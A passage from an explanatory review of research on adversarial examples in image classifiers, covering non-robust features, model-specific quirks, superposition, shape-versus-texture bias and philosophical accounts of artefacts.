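In one version, they chose the target classes at random, so the visible object was almost uncorrelated with the label. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat "deer", so the visible object perfectly predicted the wrong label. The table gives the accuracy in the final step for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

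| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs with target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, someone who learned the classes by looking at the training pictures would call every new cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The second network classified many of the new cats correctly, although every cat in its training data was labeled "deer". It could have learned to do this only from the perturbations that the attack had added to pictures of other animals and vehicles. It would have learned nothing about real cats from meaningless noise that happened to fool the first network.

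The same idea would explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Objections to the experiment

Eric Wallace objected that the second network was simply copying the first. The first network had learned from correct labels, and the perturbations could have passed on what it learned to the second. Ilyas and colleagues accept this description but reply that the perturbations could have passed on only non-robust features.

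Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the perturbations might contain weak traces of robust features, which people do use, as well as non-robust ones. Goh found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. They cannot easily explain the accuracy in the version with labels set by a fixed rule, because there the robust features as a whole point to the wrong answer.

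A more serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. The attack pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, on the correct answer. In symbols, it looked for a perturbed picture x that would

minimise L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks,

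where f is the network under attack, t the target class and y the correct one. With a budget of 8/255, the attack fooled its own network 98.6% of the time. But a newly trained network gave the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the false labels. A new network trained on pictures with ordinary perturbations classified 23.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, while one trained on the new kind classified 2.5% correctly. On 75.9% of the pictures, the second network gave the answer that the false labels implied, such as "deer" for a cat, because it had learned from the visible objects, as a person would.

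Nakkiran also found adversarial examples in a task where the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on these images. But after a network had trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

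Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had not claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, removing the others will not solve the problem. Both kinds evidently exist, but it is unclear how common each is in practice.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked how much each successful attack on the original changed the copies' combined output. If the change was less than 5% of the usual difference in output between real pictures of the two classes, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of one network rather than a pattern that all of them had learned. The table shows the share of such attacks for an ordinary network and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for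 finding weights that still work well after small changes to them.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks changed patterns that the copies also responded to. Quirks specific to one model matter mainly at very small budgets. The two kinds also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed most of the quirks but did not increase the change an attacker needed to exploit the shared patterns, which was about 0.013 per pixel on average. Adversarial training raised this to 0.051.

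Small changes to the image also often defeat attacks that exploit a network's quirks. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured adversarial examples of the type Nakkiran made, the network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. With ordinary adversarial examples, which had a perturbation budget of 16/255, it kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time.

The four copies had the same design and training data as the original, so a pattern they share may be specific to that way of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three methods that learn from pictures without labels. One learns to match altered versions of the same picture, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove noise. Li and colleagues built one set of pictures around the features of an ordinary network and another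 around those of an adversarially trained one. They applied each method to both sets, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting vectors.

On CIFAR-10, every learning method that Li and colleagues tested reached at least 79.1% of its natural-photograph accuracy when it used the robust features. With the non-robust features, the lowest figure was 30.7%. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method rather than "real" features.

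That conclusion depends on the assumption that a real feature must be useful for every kind of learning. Preserving a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting a label does little to help a method fill in hidden patches. The pattern could still occur in natural photographs and reliably predict the class. However, the experiment does undermine the idea that these patterns are so prominent in the data that any good learner would find them.

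### More features than dimensions

Another explanation starts with how a network represents features. Each layer represents an image as a vector of, say, 512 numbers. Many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the vector extends further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present. Only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network that represents thousands of features must let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

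If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, the network's reading for feature j is

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i.

A model's reading of one feature includes interference from other features whose directions overlap with it. This interference is small on an ordinary picture because only a few features are present. But suppose 100 features each overlap with the "gibbon" direction by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Together they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the gibbon reading, as much as a real gibbon might. The perturbation would look like noise to a person because the 100 features need not be related to gibbons or to one another.

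*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether superposition, the overlap between a network's representations of different features, makes networks easier to attack. It used toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks can tolerate more overlap when each feature is rarely present. As Gorton and Lewis made the features rarer, superposition increased and the networks generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which makes networks harder to attack, also reduced superposition.

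Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so the evidence from these networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, programs that describe a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned features, on several versions of an ImageNet classifier. The descriptions were more accurate for versions with more adversarial training, which suggests that their features overlapped less. Pictures altered by projected gradient descent also activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as clean pictures.

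Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the perturbations themselves. Their toy network has to find the class with the most evidence in its favour. If the matrix W compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions for classes j and k, the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning j into k is proportional to

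Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by this formula, compared with zero for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered which class had the most evidence.

Results from the toy networks also suggest why attacks transfer. When features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When the features occurred together in a strong pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

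On real images, the predictions held best when Stevinson and colleagues forced the network to compress. They measured how far a perturbation pushed towards each class other than the original and the target, and compared this with the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were compressed into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. Networks can also compress without being forced to. In a network with no such bottleneck, stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

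Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them. The superposition account partly rivals that of Ilyas and colleagues, because it attributes fragility to how a network stores a feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Gorton and Lewis nevertheless think superposition can explain the relabelling experiment because, in their view, the perturbations activate combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. The black and white images do not fit either account well, since the data have no fragile pattern and the network became vulnerable when it memorised wrong labels.

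### What robust networks respond to

If ordinary networks rely on patterns that people do not notice, networks that cannot rely on those patterns should respond to more familiar ones. Ilyas and colleagues cite an observation by Tsipras and others that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. An ordinary network's gradients tend to look like noise.

The example with two measurements shows why this might happen. The ordinary classifier's gradient is (1, 40), which points almost entirely along the second measurement, while the average cat and the average dog differ mostly in the first. Ilyas and colleagues prove for a similar model that training against ℓ2 perturbations has roughly the same effect as adding variance to every measurement. If the added variance is 0.5, the weights become 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 and 0.1/0.5025 ≈ 0.20. The gradient then points mainly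 along the first measurement, where cats and dogs visibly differ.

Ilyas and colleagues also showed the difference visually by changing the pixels of one training photograph until a network's internal vector for it matched that of an unrelated photograph. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used an ordinary network, but resembled the second when they used an adversarially trained one. Perturbations that fool robust networks can also add objects that people recognise, as happened in some of the invalid images in Bartoldson's study.

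They then trained a new network in the ordinary way on pictures made with the robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network classified 42.2% of pictures correctly under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using fragile features, even though its training pictures were made with a robust one.

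One possible reason is that the two kinds of feature are hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile patterns look meaningless on their own but are entangled with meaningful ones. So a perturbation that looks like noise might still be related to something people recognise, such as the shape of an ear.

Recognisable gradients do not show that a robust network sorts pictures as people do. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, robust classifiers often disagreed with people about pictures that lay between two categories.

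### Texture and shape

Another way to find out which features a network uses is to make two of them conflict. In a test by Geirhos and others from 2019, pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People say "cat", while many networks say "elephant". The usual score is

shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture).

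The shape bias score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that names the shape in 60 of 100 pictures and the texture in 40 therefore has the same shape bias, 0.6, as one that names the shape in 6, the texture in 4 and something else in the other 90. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that the supposed texture sometimes contains recognisable outlines, so a network could pick the "texture" class because of a shape.

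Training can change how strongly neural networks prefer texture to shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) modelled training on how human vision develops and produced networks that rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compared standard image encoders with encoders whose training also used language. On small pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues, the standard encoders mostly followed texture, while the language-guided encoders relied much more on shape.

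This suggests that vision-language models, which also learn from pictures and text together, may depend less on texture than the classifiers of 2019 did. But the comparison covers only encoders, and a complete vision-language model also has a language part that can affect its answer.

When cues conflict, a model's answer also depends on how strong the evidence from each cue is, so the answer alone does not reveal how much weight the model gives each one. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separates strength from weight in cases where a text contradicts a picture. Suppose the text provides 4 units of evidence for one answer and a blurred picture provides 2 units for another, and the model multiplies the picture's evidence by 1.5. The model follows the text, by 4 to 3, although it favours pictures. Using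 two adjustable numbers for these biases, Barua and colleagues accurately predicted which source a model would follow for combinations of damaged text and pictures that they had not used to fit the numbers.

The same caution applies to tests of shape and texture. A network that labels a picture of a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant may still give shape plenty of weight. The picture may contain elephant skin in every patch and only a weak outline of a cat.

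### From errors to perception

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) warns against inferring that a network cannot perceive pictures as people do from the fact that it calls a panda a gibbon where no person would. This inference confuses what a system does with what it knows, which linguists and psychologists call performance and competence. For example, babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which shows that they expect objects to fall. Firestone suggests that they may drop toys because they cannot control their hands well.

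Sometimes the difference remains after researchers have removed such obstacles. Chimpanzees cannot speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure with grammar was much better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak.

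Firestone recommends accounting for the different limits of people and machines when comparing them. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. The blurring layer in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues gave the network a human limit, and asking people to choose from a network's labels gave them a machine's limit. Both changes made people and networks look somewhat more alike, but differences remained.

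The relabelling experiment makes it hard to dismiss the remaining differences between networks and people as mere errors by the networks, because another network could learn to recognise real cats from the patterns in the perturbations. Limited eyesight may explain why people miss the faintest patterns, but it explains less at perturbation budgets where people can often see the perturbation and still don't use it to name the object.

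The errors are therefore good evidence that networks use information that people do not, but much weaker evidence that networks lack the information that people do use. After the attack on the two measurements, the first still favors "cat" for a typical cat, but the second outweighs it. A network that labels a panda "gibbon" may likewise have detected much of what makes the animal look like a panda. To find out, researchers have to examine its internal vectors or ask it something else about the picture.

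Correct answers are no safer a guide to perception. If a person and a network each get 90% of pictures right and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pictures. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore recommend checking whether people and networks find the same pictures difficult. The measure they describe, error consistency, corrects for agreement by chance:

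(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example, observed agreement of 82% would give a score of 0, and 91% would give 0.5. In 2023, Wichmann and Geirhos judged deep networks to be "promising" but "not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects.

### Real patterns or artefacts

A model that uses information people do not use is not necessarily making a mistake. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner compares networks to animals with four kinds of colour receptor instead of the usual human three. These animals can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that are invisible to most people. The contrasts are real and may help explain why one bird finds another attractive. Some non-robust features might be real in the same way.

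Buckner's main point is that a pattern can also be an artefact, which is neither a real property of the object nor random noise. An instrument produces artefacts in a regular way when it interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, though the horn does not change. Someone who does not understand this Doppler effect will draw the wrong conclusion about the horn, but someone who does can use it to work out the train's speed.

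His example closest to neural networks is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal, but it overshoots where the signal jumps. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot reliably indicates where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal at that point.

Buckner suggests looking for a pattern with several independent methods, because an artefact of one method is unlikely to turn up in the others. Later experiments by Li and colleagues come close to such a test. Non-robust features carried over between network designs, so they are probably not artefacts of a particular design. But they did not carry over between ways of learning, and may well be artefacts of training with labels. Superposition would also fit Buckner's description of an artefact, because the interference in the toy networks depended both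 on which features occur together in the data and on how tightly the network had to compress them.

Whether to remove an artefact depends on what one wants to know. Buckner points out that the Gibbs overshoot could help a program find the separate phases of each beat in a heart recording. If the program used the same overshoot to measure the heart's voltage and calibrate a pacemaker, the error could be serious.
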